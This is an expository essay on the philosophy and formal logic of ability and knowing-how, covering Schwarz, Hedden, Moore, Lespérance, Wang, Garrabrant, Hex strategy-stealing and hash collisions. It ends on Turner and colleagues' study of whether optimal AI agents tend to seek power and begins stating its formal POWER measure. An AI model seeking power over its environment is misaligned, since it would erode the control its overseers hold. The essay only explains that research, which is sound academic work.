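Skills that people can't put into words can be harder for Analysis 1 to account for. A cyclist can't explain how she keeps her balance, but this causes no difficulty as long as she knows that she would ride if she decided to. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman, discussed in *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020), is more troublesome. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and in doing so selects among thousands of slightly different settings of his joints. He doesn't think of them in those terms and couldn't name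 the one he needs, yet Analysis 1 seems to require that he can somehow pick out the successful intention in advance.

In Schwarz's later version, Analysis 2, an agent can φ transparently if there is a relevant possible world in which she φs as a result of a volitional state that gives her good grounds to believe she will φ, again provided φing is under her control. The marksman has such grounds once he has taken aim, whether or not he can describe his aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about what a skill like his consists in. Carlotta Pavese and Bob Beddor hold that it is knowledge of facts. Others regard it as an ability that takes practice to develop and maintain, or as one that lets the agent adjust her intentions flexibly to suit her goals.

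A retired ski instructor has the opposite problem to Maisy's. She knows how to ski and can still teach others, but she is no longer physically able to ski herself. She appears to be a counterexample to Gilbert Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is simply being able to do it. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson use a case like hers to support the view that knowing how to ski is knowing, of some way of skiing, that it is a way for one to ski. On this view, Maisy doesn't know how to open the safe, because she knows that there is some way for her to open it but doesn't know which number to dial.

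Katherine Hawley and Yuri Cath discuss a reply on Ryle's behalf, that perhaps the instructor is still able to ski, if this only requires that she would succeed in some relevant set of circumstances, which need not be the actual ones. David Boylan suggests instead that "she knows how to ski" has two readings, only one of which implies ability. Who is right doesn't much matter for whether she could ski to a hut tonight. She satisfies condition (ii) of Analysis 1, because she would know what to do if her body allowed it. But she fails condition (i), because no decision would get her down the slope, whereas Maisy satisfies (i) and fails (ii).

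### Whether true belief would be enough

Suppose Maisy dreams of the number 448-961-5237 and wakes up convinced that it opens the safe. She is right, but only by coincidence, so her belief isn't knowledge. She could still open the safe just by deciding to, and she could now successfully follow the advice "open the safe." For the purpose of opening the safe, her belief is as good as knowledge for as long as she holds it.

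But the dream gives her no good reason to rely on the number. If one wrong attempt would set off an alarm, she would be reckless to dial it, even though it happens to be right. Analysis 2 requires more than true belief but less than knowledge, namely that she has good grounds for the belief. Schwarz compares his two analyses with a familiar example. A man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the correct time, and he has reason to think that it works. Most philosophers deny that he knows the time. He can tell the time according to Analysis 2 but not Analysis 1. Schwarz prefers the verdict of Analysis 2 but doesn't argue for it.

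Schwarz thinks even belief is unnecessary in some cases. Suppose Cyril gives a probability of 40% to the correct ten digits of π and a much lower probability to every other sequence. He thinks his best guess is probably wrong. Schwarz still counts him as able to recite the digits, which seems reasonable, since Cyril would get them right if he did his best.

Knowing that an action will succeed doesn't make someone able to achieve a goal if she gets that knowledge only after forming the intention to act. If Maisy were wired to a brain scanner that gave a signal as soon as it detected an intention to dial the right number, and she happened to form that intention, she would then know that she was about to open the safe. But the signal wouldn't help her choose which intention to form, so she would be no more able to open the safe than before. Her grounds have to be available when she decides,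 without further information from outside. Whether a success that rests on a lucky belief is itself lucky is a separate question.

### When an agent is wrong about its options

Decision theory makes the problem more pressing, because it tells an agent to choose the best of its options and so needs a list of them. On the standard theory, the best option is the one with the highest *expected utility*. To calculate it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by the probability that the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the option, and then add up the results:

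EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

Suppose a hotel guest on the second floor has to get a heavy suitcase to the street. She believes that she can carry it down the stairs or take the passenger lift. But the passenger lift is out of order, and there is a goods lift round the corner that she has never heard of. Either lift would be better than the stairs. If the theory's recommendation is the goods lift, she would have to use something she doesn't know exists, and if it is the passenger lift, she would have to do something impossible. The stairs are the only option that she both knows about and can take, but a sensible person with her beliefs would try the passenger lift first.

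Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, approaches the problem through the *subjective ought*, which depends on how the agent believes the world to be. If your friend has a headache and you have good reason to think some pills are painkillers, you subjectively ought to hand them over, even if they are really rat poison. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide people, serve as a basis for praise and blame, and predict what a rational person will do. He concludes that an agent must be able to take each of her options and must believe that she can, and that her options must depend only on her beliefs and desires.

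In one of Hedden's examples, a hiker called Jane comes to a raging creek that is up to mid-thigh deep. She is able to wade across, and this would be best for her, but she seriously doubts that she can do it. Hedden denies that she ought to cross, so her options can't simply be whatever she is able to do. The blog post *What are our options? (again)* accepts that such cases refute this definition but denies that Jeffrey and David Lewis, to whom Hedden attributes it, ever held it. Her options also can't be whatever she *believes* she can do, because she might be wrong. Nor can they be whatever she *knows* she can do, because a twin with exactly the same beliefs might be unable to cross the creek in front of her. The twins would then have different options although everything looks the same to them.

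Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are all and only the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane can decide to wade across, to look upstream for an easier crossing or to turn back. To work out the value of deciding to wade, she considers the chances that she would make it and that the current would sweep her away. The guest with the suitcase can decide to take the passenger lift even though she can't take it. She ought to decide this, and when nothing happens she will face a new choice with better information.

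### Decisions that an agent cannot make

Whether someone can make a decision also depends on the outside world. In cases like Frankfurt's, another person is ready to interfere with the agent's brain if she is about to decide the wrong way. Hedden replies that the rational "ought" doesn't apply to a person whose decisions are being disrupted like this. In later work, he limits this exception to cases where the interference would block what seems to be her best option.

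Koon (2020) finds this unconvincing in *Options Must Be External*. He imagines choosing between investing his savings, spending them on lottery tickets and jumping into a woodchipper, when an imp would stop him from deciding to invest. He would still be irrational to choose the woodchipper over the lottery tickets, so the "ought" must still apply to him.

Koon also argues that Hedden's requirements together leave nobody with any options. For any person at any moment, there could be a double in exactly the same mental state who dies immediately afterwards. The double has no options, because she can't do anything, not even make a decision. If options depend only on mental states, the original person has none either. The argument assumes that even a decision takes some time. Hedden describes decisions as instantaneous or nearly so, and if they were strictly instantaneous, the double could make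 one before she died. It is hard to believe that any human decision takes no time, so Koon's argument looks sound on this point. He concludes that a person's options depend partly on the world around her. He therefore sees no need to restrict options to decisions, and proposes combinations of basic bodily movements instead.

### Options without a description

Schwarz agrees with Hedden that options are something like decisions, but he thinks we have to be more careful about how an agent represents them. A description of an option must not contain anything the agent doesn't know. Suppose you are 90% sure that a berry is a blueberry, but it may instead be a poisonous tutsan berry. Eating a blueberry is worth 1 to you, eating a tutsan berry is worth −20, and eating nothing is worth 0. The expected utility of eating the berry is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1, so you should leave it alone. But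 if it is in fact a blueberry and we list your option as "eating a blueberry", the calculation leaves out the risk and gives 1.

An agent needs more than certainty that she can do the thing described. Suppose you have two berries in front of you and know that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. You can be certain that some decision of yours would lead to your eating the blueberry, but you couldn't become certain that you were going to eat it just by deciding to. Schwarz therefore considers a stricter condition, that an agent must be able to become certain of an option merely by choosing it. This condition excludes eating the blueberry for much the same reason that Maisy can't open the safe transparently.

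Ordinary descriptions of decisions don't meet this condition either. "I decide to hit the target" fits thousands of the marksman's possible decisions. "I decide to set my joints in exactly this way" picks out just one, but he wouldn't recognise his decision under that description. If it were an adequate description, he would be irrational not to win a prize we offered for deciding on one particular setting of his joints. A person may also be unsure whether she has decided something, or whether she has the willpower to decide it.

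Schwarz's solution is easiest to see in a robot. Its designers give it a set of internal labels, X₁, X₂ and so on, each connected to a signal for its motors, and the robot chooses among the labels. It assigns probabilities to the results of choosing each one. For X₂, these might be an 80% chance of moving left and a 20% chance of staying put because the floor is slippery. The label itself doesn't mean "move left" or "send current down the red wire", and nothing follows from it by logic alone. If the robot learns that the floor is dry, it changes the probabilities but keeps the same options. Schwarz suggests that we should model people in the same way, though he admits that human decisions are more complicated.

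On this view, one option for the guest with the suitcase is the decision that normally leads to her taking the passenger lift. It looks best to her because she expects the lift to come. The decision that would take her round the corner to the goods lift is also an option, but she has no reason to expect anything good from it. Not knowing about the goods lift therefore affects what she expects from that option but doesn't remove it. This view is simpler to apply to single movements than to long plans, which she may never think of.

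Schwarz has no better answer than Hedden to the demons and imps. He restricts decision theory to cases where the agent has full control over her decisions, and admits that this sets aside possible counterexamples. Both can therefore explain how someone chooses rationally while misjudging what her decisions will lead to, but have trouble with someone who is wrong about which decisions she can make.

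### The puzzle of the perspectival "ought"

In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz traces the difficulty to assumptions that most people accept when they judge what someone ought to do given her limited information. He calls this the *perspectival* "ought". The puzzle has three premises.

- *Supervenience.* If two agents have the same perspective, they perspectivally ought to do the same things.
- *"Ought" implies "can".* If an agent ought to do something, everything needed for her to do it here and now is in place. It would be absurd to insist that Jones, who is lost in the woods, should consult the map on his phone when the battery is dead.
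- *Link.* If an agent's perspective settles that she can or can't do something, her evidence guarantees it.

Suppose that an agent ought to φ. By Supervenience, her perspective alone settles that she ought to φ. "She ought to φ" entails "she can φ", and a perspective that settles something also settles whatever follows from it. So her perspective settles that she can φ. By Link, her evidence guarantees that she can φ. So nobody ought to do anything unless her evidence guarantees that she can do it. But people are often unsure of what they can do, and we don't think this frees them from every "ought".

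The principle that "ought" implies "can't do better" makes the problem worse, because the agent's evidence would also have to guarantee that no better act is available. Some philosophers, including Peter Graham, respond by denying that this kind of "ought" implies "can". Schwarz prefers to keep all three premises and look more closely at what the agent ought to do.

He adapts an example from Frank Jackson, in which Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A would relieve the symptoms. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient and the other would kill him, and Jill can't find out which is which. She ought to give him drug A. But suppose somebody has secretly thrown drug A away and put the deadly drug C in its packaging. Jill can no longer give him drug A, so it seems wrong to say that she ought to. We would say instead that she ought to give him the drug in the packet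 marked A. She can do this, although the drug will kill him.

We can make the same move whenever there is doubt about what she can do. The packet might be empty, so perhaps she only ought to open it. She might be about to have a seizure, so perhaps she only ought to *try* to open it. If we do this for every such doubt, what she ought to do is always an inner act of trying or deciding, which Schwarz calls a *willing*, and she can never be in doubt about which willings are open to her. In everyday conversation we ignore possibilities like seizures and empty packets, which is why we can truly say that a doctor ought to give a certain drug.

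Schwarz admits that it looks crazy to suppose that we have infallible knowledge of a special kind of inner act. He thinks the example of the robot explains why we still reason as if we did. The robot can be wrong about whether X₂ will raise its arm, but doubting whether X₂ is on its list would be of little use to it. Its designers would probably build it to take the list for granted. If we work similarly, willings are a useful fiction, and no real event in the brain has all the features we attribute to willings.

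On this account, an agent has to learn what its commands do, but not which commands it can give. The robot might start by giving commands at random and observing the results. Once X₂ has raised its arm many times when nothing was in the way, the robot has good grounds for expecting this to happen again. It can also generalize to things it has never done. If it has lifted several weights below 18 kilograms and several above, it can be fairly confident of lifting 18, because it has not found gaps like that in its abilities before. Maisy can't learn the combination like this, because when one number fails, she learns almost nothing about the others.

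## Definitions of ability in logic and planning

Maisy's problem can arise with only two possibilities, far fewer than the ten billion combinations of her lock. *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus* (Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues, 2000) describes an agent in front of two doors. She knows that there is a treasure behind one and a monster behind the other, but not which is which. There are two possible states, and she has two actions.

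| State | Go through door 1 | Go through door 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasure behind door 1 | Treasure | Monster |
| Treasure behind door 2 | Monster | Treasure |

In each state, one door leads to the treasure, but neither door leads to it in both states. Now suppose that door 1 has a window. She can look through it, then go through door 1 if she sees the treasure and door 2 if she sees the monster. This plan gets her the treasure in both states. A good definition of ability should therefore count her as able to get the treasure if there is a window, and unable if there isn't.

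### The order of the quantifiers

Without the window, only the first of these two claims is true:

- For every state, there is an action that gets her the treasure (∀s ∃a).
- There is an action that gets her the treasure in every state (∃a ∀s).

The two claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. The second claim implies the first, but the first doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't imply that one person is everybody's mother.

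There is a matching pair of claims about knowledge. The agent knows that some action will get her the treasure, but she doesn't know of any particular action that it will. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang 2016) traces this distinction to Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 work founded the modern logic of knowledge. A detective may know that somebody murdered the banker without knowing who did. If K stands for "she knows that", the detective has K∃x but lacks ∃xK. The two pairs match because Hintikka's logic, like KARO, treats knowledge as truth in every state that the agent hasn't ruled out. The agent therefore knows that some action works if each of those states contains an action that works, even if the action differs from state to state. She knows of a particular action that it works only if that same action works in all of them.

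Hintikka saw that a true answer may still be useless. If we ask who gave the first speech, "the first speaker" doesn't help us. "The door to the treasure" is just as unhelpful if we ask which door to take.

Such answers are surprisingly hard to exclude. The single rule "go through door 1 if the treasure is there, and otherwise through door 2" leads to the treasure in both states. Whenever each state contains a successful action, we can combine those actions into a rule like this one, so if we let an agent choose any rule, the difference between the two orders disappears. But an agent can't follow the rule about the doors without knowing where the treasure is. A definition of ability therefore has to specify which rules an agent can follow, and the definitions below do this in different ways.

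### Descriptions that an agent can carry out

Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, requires two things for an agent to be able to achieve a goal. She must be physically able to perform some action that would achieve it, and she must have the information she needs to carry out the plan. Planning programs used to require only the physical ability, and Moore used a locked safe to show that this is not enough. His main thesis is that the information needed always amounts to knowing *what action to take*. Someone who wants to ring Smith may know that she has to dial Smith's number, but not whether this means dialling 221-1111 or 221-1112.

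As *Know-How* summarises the theory, an agent knows how to achieve a goal by a plan if she knows that the plan would achieve it and can identify each action in the plan. To identify an action, she has to know it under a *rigid designator*, a name that picks out the same action in every possible world. "Dial 221-1111" is such a name, but "dial Smith's number" isn't, because Smith might have had a different number.

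Without a window, no plan for getting the treasure meets both conditions. The agent knows that "go through the door to the treasure" would succeed, but she can't identify the action. She can identify "go through door 1" but doesn't know that it would succeed.

With a window, the plan is "look, then go through door 1 if the treasure is there and otherwise through door 2". Moore treats a plan like this as a description of a sequence of actions. If the treasure is behind door 1, the plan describes looking and then going through door 1. In an earlier version of his theory, he needed a separate rule that an agent must know whether the "if" part of a plan is true. The new version doesn't need this rule, because someone who doesn't know whether the "if" part is true doesn't know which actions the plan describes.

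She doesn't know this when she sets out, but she can expect to know it by the time she has to choose a door. Moore allows for plans like this. In his example, a man who has a safe's combination written on a piece of paper can open the safe by reading the paper and then dialling, even if he didn't know the number beforehand.

To explain why looking helps, Moore also wanted his theory to derive what an agent learns from an observation, so that nobody would have to list in advance what each observation reveals. He compares looking to dipping litmus paper into a liquid to find out whether it is an acid. To learn anything about the liquid, a chemist has to know that somebody has dipped the paper, what colour it is now, and how the colour depends on the acidity. If she only finds a piece of red paper on a table, she learns nothing about any liquid. Similarly, an agent who sees a monster through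 the window can infer that the treasure is behind door 2 only if she knows that the window is in door 1 and that the monster and the treasure are in different rooms.

As the case of the Olympic runner showed, someone can identify an action without being able to perform it, so we also need to state each action's physical prerequisites.

### Knowing the next step

Lespérance and colleagues define ability in the situation calculus, a logical language that McCarthy and Hayes helped to develop. In this language, the world is always in some situation, and it changes only when an agent acts. The term *do(a, s)* denotes the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. Each action has an axiom that specifies when it is possible. For example, the agent can pick up an object if and only if her hands are empty and she is next to it. Some actions, such as looking through a window or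 reading the combination of a safe, change only what she knows.

Their definition uses an *action selection function* σ, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. It has two parts.

- CanGet(φ, σ, s) is true if following σ from situation *s* leads to a situation in which the agent knows that the goal φ holds. Every action on the way must be possible, and before each step she must know which action σ prescribes next.
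- Can(φ, s) = ∃σ Know(CanGet(φ, σ, now), s). In words, there is a rule of which she knows, in *s*, that she can get to the goal by following it.

The rule "go through the door with the treasure behind it" fails the first part because she doesn't know which door that is. If the rule is "always go through door 1", she knows what to do, but not that it will get her the treasure. With the window, a third rule is to look first and then go through the right door. The first step is the same in both states, so she can follow it, and after looking she knows which door to go through. So she can get the treasure.

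A harder test is an agent who wants to cut down a tree but doesn't know how many blows it will take. She can check after each blow whether the tree has fallen. It seems clear that she can cut it down by chopping and checking until it falls, and she also has this ability under the definition.

A simpler definition gives the wrong answer for the tree. Under this definition, an agent can achieve a goal in zero steps if she knows that the goal already holds, and in at most *k* steps if there is an action that she knows would leave her able to achieve it in at most *k* − 1. This works for the doors, where two steps are enough. With the tree, the order of the quantifiers matters again, because she knows that some number of blows will be enough, but there is no particular number that she knows will be enough.

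If she can't check whether the tree is down, the definition implies that she can't cut it down, because she would never know that she had finished. This may sound odd, since a blindfolded woman with an axe would fell the tree if she kept swinging for long enough. The definition gives the right answer if we want to know whether she could carry out the instruction "fell the tree and then stop", but it is less convincing if all that matters is whether the tree comes down.

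How detailed a plan has to be depends on who will carry it out. Lespérance and colleagues compare a smart agent, who thinks ahead at each choice, with a dumb one, who picks arbitrarily whenever the instructions leave something open. Suppose the instructions are "look through the window, pick a door, go through it and end up at the treasure". A smart agent will pick the door with the treasure, but a dumb one may pick the wrong door, so she needs instructions that specify which door to take in each case. She doesn't need to know why they work, as long as she trusts the person who wrote them. A perfectly smart agent hardly needs a plan. Lespérance and colleagues prove that she can achieve a goal exactly when she knows how to carry out the instruction "until you know that you have achieved it, do something".

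Their definition also has a gap, because it requires that an agent always knows whether she knows something but not that what she "knows" is true. If she is convinced that the treasure is behind door 1 when it is behind door 2, she satisfies the definition but will meet the monster. We can close the gap by adding that only truths count as knowledge, as Moore does. But together with the other requirements, this implies that an agent always knows when she doesn't know something. Moore rejects that implication because a person with a false belief normally thinks that she knows it.

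Another response is to accept that agents make mistakes. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, defines knowing how in terms of belief. The agent ranks situations by how plausible they are, and when an observation rules out the most plausible ones, it considers the next most plausible. For example, a robot that thinks it has picked up a cup may find its hand empty and conclude that its grip failed. The agent can also discover that it was wrong about what it knows how to do.

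### Plans that ignore what the agent sees

*A Logic of Knowing How* (Wang 2015) introduces a single symbol, Kh, for knowing how. The formula Kh(ψ, φ) means that the agent knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if there is a plan such that, for every starting state in which ψ holds, every outcome of the plan satisfies φ. The quantifier order is ∃∀∀, and the second "for all" is needed because an action may have several possible outcomes. Each step of the plan must also be possible whatever the outcomes of the earlier steps. If pushing a door only sometimes opens it, "push the door and walk through" fails this condition, because the agent can't walk through a closed door.

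This condition excludes luck, since someone who happens to buy the winning lottery ticket had no plan that was bound to win. The ψ covers physical prerequisites. A chef who has run out of sugar still knows how to bake a cake *given that she has the ingredients*. Whether Kh(ψ, φ) is true doesn't depend on the agent's actual state, so the operator is closer to general than to specific ability. Whether the chef can bake a cake now also depends on whether she has the ingredients.

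In the door example, the agent knows how to get the treasure given that it is behind door 1, and also given that it is behind door 2. But she doesn't know how to get it given only that it is behind one of them, because no plan works from both starting states. Wang gives a similar example of a doctor who has a treatment for each of two possible causes of a symptom. If she can't tell which cause is present, and the wrong treatment may kill the patient, she would be irresponsible to claim that she knows how to cure him.

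Adding a window makes no difference, because a plan in Wang's logic is a fixed sequence of actions and can't vary with what the agent sees. If the plan is to look and then go through a particular door, it fails in one of the two states, whichever door that is. By this definition, she still doesn't know how to get the treasure.

The restriction comes from *conformant planning*, a branch of artificial intelligence that looks for fixed plans that work despite uncertainty about the starting state. In one of Wang's examples, a person lost on one floor of a building doesn't know which of several places she is in, but moving right and then up the map leads to safety from all of them. So the definition covers only what an agent can be sure of achieving without using any observations, which is less than we usually mean when we say that somebody knows how to do something.

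Areces, Fervari and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic*, make a different criticism of Wang's definition, on which an agent fails to know how to do something only if no suitable plan exists. They object that she may have a good plan but be unable to tell it apart from a bad one. For example, a novice baker may not realise that it matters whether she adds the milk or the flour first, or that opening the oven once is fine but opening it repeatedly isn't. Areces and colleagues therefore group the plans whose effects an agent can't tell apart, and count her as knowing how to achieve a goal only if every plan in some group achieves it. They also leave out plans she isn't aware of. Suppose somebody tells the treasure hunter to take the left-hand door, but she mixes up left and right. Her two plans then belong to the same group, and since one of them leads to the monster,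 she doesn't know how to get the treasure.

### The same action in situations that look the same

*Strategically Knowing How* (Fervari, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) uses *uniform strategies* to allow plans that depend on observations while excluding the rule that simply picks the right door. A strategy prescribes an action for each situation, and it is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent can't tell apart. The treasure hunter can't tell the two states apart until she looks, so a uniform strategy can send her through a different door in each state only after she has looked.

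Their own example is about a doctor whose patient is in pain and may have an allergy. If the patient doesn't have the allergy, pills will cure the pain, and surgery isn't an option. If he does have it, the pills may not work, but surgery will. The doctor can test for the allergy, so she has a uniform strategy: test him, then give him pills if the result is negative and operate if it is positive.

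Fervari and colleagues define knowing how to achieve φ as having a uniform strategy that, from any state the agent can't distinguish from the actual one, always ends after finitely many steps with φ true. The same strategy must work from all of these states. They note that knowing how can't be defined as knowing that there is a uniform strategy that succeeds. The doors example shows why, even without the window. "Go through door 1" is a uniform strategy, because it prescribes the same action in both states, and it succeeds if the treasure is behind door 1. "Go through door 2" is also uniform and succeeds in the other state. The agent knows that some uniform strategy succeeds in each state, but she doesn't know which door to take.

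The definition has several consequences for what agents know how to do.

- If an agent knows how to get into a position where she will know how to achieve something, she already knows how to achieve it. The treasure hunter therefore knows how to get the treasure before she has looked through the window.
- Knowing how to do each of two things doesn't imply knowing how to do both together. A man may know how to get drunk and know how to drive, but not how to drive when drunk.
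- An agent always knows whether she knows how to do something.

The last consequence is hard to accept when it is applied to people who underestimate themselves. Dotty is in an unlocked room but can't rule out that the door is locked. No strategy gets her out in every state that she considers possible, so by this definition she doesn't know how to get out, and she knows that she doesn't. By Schwarz's less demanding definition of transparent ability, she can get out. The stricter definition suits a planner that needs a guarantee of success before it starts, but Schwarz's seems better for judging whether Dotty could have left the room.

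### Options and environments

Scott Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames*, from 2020, doesn't mention knowledge at all. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and an environment. The agent is represented only by her set of options. If *a·e* is the world that results from option *a* in environment *e*, then an outcome S, which is a set of worlds, is *ensurable* if

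∃a ∈ A ∀e ∈ E: a·e ∈ S.

An outcome is ensurable if some option yields it in every environment. The table of the two doors is a frame, with an environment in each row and an option in each column. Getting the treasure isn't ensurable, because neither column has "treasure" in both rows. Adding the option "look, then go through the door with the treasure" makes it ensurable, because that option's column has "treasure" in both rows.

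The rows and columns we include determine how much knowledge the theory requires of the agent. For Maisy, we could draw a frame with a row for every possible combination of the lock. No single number opens the safe in every row, so opening it isn't ensurable. But if we include only a row for the actual combination, dialling 448-961-5237 ensures that the safe opens. This second frame gives the same answer as Schwarz's effective ability. We could also give the treasure hunter the option "go through the door with the treasure" even if there is no window. The theory has no rule against this, so whoever draws the frame has to leave out options that the agent lacks the information to carry out.

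Ensurability also doesn't require the agent to know which option would succeed. If she hasn't noticed a window, looking through it first may still be one of her options, which would make getting the treasure ensurable. The order of quantifiers guarantees that she knows what to do only if the rows are the states *she* hasn't ruled out and she knows what each option does in each of them.

An outcome that will happen anyway is also ensurable. *Know-How* accepts a similar result for what it calls raw ability, which ignores the agent's knowledge. In this sense, everybody is able to bring about the return of Halley's comet, because it will return whatever anyone does. In the logic of Fervari and colleagues, an agent knows how to achieve anything she already knows to be true, by doing nothing. Garrabrant's stronger notion of *control* excludes such outcomes, because an agent controls whether an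 outcome happens only if she has one option that ensures it and another that prevents it.

| Definition | Physical prerequisites | Knowledge | Sensing | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore | A separate requirement, besides information | That the plan works, and which actions it consists of | Yes, and the theory derives what the agent learns | Yes, since only truths count as knowledge |
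| Lespérance and colleagues | Each action must be possible when its turn comes | That the rule works, and what the next action is at each step | Yes | In every situation she thinks possible |
| Wang | The plan must never get stuck, and further conditions go into ψ | What her actions do | No, because plans are fixed sequences | From every state in which ψ holds |
| Fervari and colleagues | The action must be possible in all the states she can't tell apart | Of a particular strategy, that it works | Yes | From every state she can't distinguish from the actual one |
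| Garrabrant | The set of options leaves out what she can't do | None | Only through options that depend on the environment | In every environment in the frame |

### Agents that draw every conclusion

Suppose there is no window, but the doors are numbered 8,627 and 8,633. A notice says that the treasure is behind the door with the prime number, and the treasure hunter knows that the notice is true. Since 8,633 is 89 × 97 and 8,627 is prime, the treasure is behind door 8,627. Most people would have to do some arithmetic to find this out. But according to the theories of Moore, of Lespérance and colleagues, and of Fervari and colleagues, she knows it as soon as she reads the notice.

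They have this result because they treat knowledge as truth in every state that the agent hasn't ruled out. If P and "if P, then Q" are both true in all those states, so is Q. So an agent knows everything that follows from what she knows, which logicians call *logical omniscience*. She also knows all the facts of arithmetic, because they are the same in every possible state. Wang's operator, which doesn't mention knowledge of facts, has the same result here because going through door 8,627 succeeds from every state in which the notice is true.

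Moore knew that real people aren't like this. He called his assumption the epistemological version of the "frictionless case" in physics, where we ignore friction to keep a problem simple. He also thought it resembles how we reason about each other, since we usually assume that other people can draw the same conclusions we do unless we have evidence otherwise. Singh explains in *Know-How* that most formal theories describe what an agent knows implicitly, and that how much this differs from her explicit knowledge depends on her computing power.

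Some logicians have tried to weaken the assumption. Kurt Konolige represents an agent by an initial set of beliefs and a process of deduction that may derive only some of their consequences. In Wang's logic, anyone who knows how to get from *p* to *r*, and from *r* to *q*, also knows how to get from *p* to *q*. Areces and colleagues object that such a person may not have worked out how to combine the two plans, and their own logic doesn't include this principle.

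But their definition doesn't help with the numbered doors. If the treasure hunter knows how to go through door 8,627, then every plan in one of her groups takes her through it. The treasure is behind that door in every state in which the notice is true, so all these plans take her to the treasure, and she counts as knowing how to get it. The definition gives this result however long the numbers are, but if each had a hundred digits, a woman with only pencil and paper might well be no better off for reading the notice.

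## Actions that exist but that the agent cannot find

A woman who doesn't know the combination of a lock can still open it by trying every number, if she has enough time. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, so at four seconds a try it takes her at most about 67 minutes. A ten-digit lock like the one on Maisy's safe could take her up to about 1,270 years.

If all N combinations are equally likely and she has time for n tries, never repeating a combination, her chance of opening the lock in time is n/N, or 1 if n is at least N. She can make 150 tries in ten minutes, 900 in an hour and 7,200 in an eight-hour day.

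| Digits | Ten minutes | One hour | Eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 90% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 9% | 72% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.09% | 0.72% |
| 10 | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 1.4 million |

There is no number of digits at which she suddenly stops being able to open the lock, so this ability comes in degrees. We can get a yes or no answer by choosing a threshold for her chance of success, but the right threshold depends on why we are asking. If the lock is on her own bicycle, she may say she can open it within the hour because a 90% chance is good enough. A jeweller choosing a lock for his shop may worry if a burglar has a one in a thousand chance of opening it.

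Her chance also depends on how she searches. If she picks a number at random each time without keeping track of the ones she has tried, she has only a 59% chance of opening the three-digit lock in an hour, although the lock and her hands are the same.

An action is *findable* for an agent if she would discover it with the time, information and computing power she has. Dialling 448-961-5237 is physically possible for Maisy, but it isn't findable for her as a way to open the safe. If someone told her the first seven digits, she would have only 1,000 combinations left to try and would find the right one within 67 minutes.

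### Having every fact and still no winning move

Maisy lacks a fact, but a player of the board game Hex can have every relevant fact and still be unable to find the winning moves. Hex has a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. One player tries to join two opposite sides with a chain of her stones, and the other tries to join the remaining two. The players take turns placing a stone on any empty cell, and the stones never move. A full board always contains a winning chain for exactly one player, so there are no draws.

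The mathematician John Nash proved in the late 1940s that the first player has a winning strategy on any board with equal sides. His argument is now called *strategy stealing*.

1. Hex is a finite game without chance, hidden information or draws. One of the players must therefore have a strategy that wins whatever the other does.
2. Suppose that it is the second player.
3. The first player can then put her first stone anywhere, ignore it, and answer her opponent's moves as the second player's strategy prescribes. If the strategy tells her to play on the cell where her extra stone already is, she plays on any other empty cell and ignores that stone instead.
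4. An extra stone never hurts its owner in Hex, so she wins. But both players can't have a winning strategy.
5. So the second player doesn't have one, and the first player does.

The proof doesn't identify any good moves. On a 3-by-3 board, the players can fill the cells in only 9! = 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all. On the common 11-by-11 board, the number of orders has 201 digits. People have used computers to work out winning strategies for small boards, but nobody knows one for large boards.

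Howard-Snyder's winning sequence against Karpov would depend on his replies, which she couldn't know in advance. A winning strategy in Hex works against every reply, so the rules alone determine which moves win, and the first player doesn't need to know anything about her opponent. Theories that make agents logically omniscient imply that the first player would know a winning strategy as soon as she had learned the rules.

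Cryptographers face a similar problem with hash functions. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, such as 256 zeros and ones. There are more possible files than strings, so some pairs of files, called *collisions*, must give the same string. People who sign documents electronically often sign only the short string, so anyone who could produce collisions might get a signature on one document and attach it to another.

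For any particular hash function, some collision (two files with the same hash) exists, and so does a short program that contains the two files and prints them. No particular function is therefore secure under the natural definition, which requires that no quick program print a collision. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2006) discusses this difficulty. When cryptographers call such a function secure, they mean that no human being knows such a program, and what people know is hard to express in a mathematical definition about which programs exist.

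One way round the problem is to pick a hash function at random from a large family. The family is secure if no single quick program finds collisions for more than a tiny share of its members. This avoids the problem because, although each function has a program that prints a collision for it, there may be no single quick program that does so for every function. Rogaway proposes another solution that keeps the function fixed. The designer of a system shows how to turn any attack on it into an explicit program that prints a collision. Anyone who knew how to break the system would then also know how to print a collision, which, as far as we can tell, nobody does.

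The actions people can find also change over time. The hash function SHA-1 dates from 1995, but researchers first published a collision for it (two different inputs with the same hash) in 2017. Anybody with a keyboard could have typed a short program that prints those inputs in 1996, but nobody could have found it. A student today can copy it from the internet.

### Power as average success

If ability depended only on which policies exist, the first player at Hex would be able to beat everybody. A well-known measure of power has this consequence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They were studying whether highly intelligent artificial agents would tend to seek power, but the definition applies to any agent.

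They model the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. The agent is always in one of finitely many states, and it chooses an action that takes it to another state, possibly with some randomness. A *reward function* R represents a goal by giving each state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, but later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one.

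Let V(s, R, γ) be the total that the best possible policy would collect from state s. The agent's power in s is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, R, γ) − R(s)],

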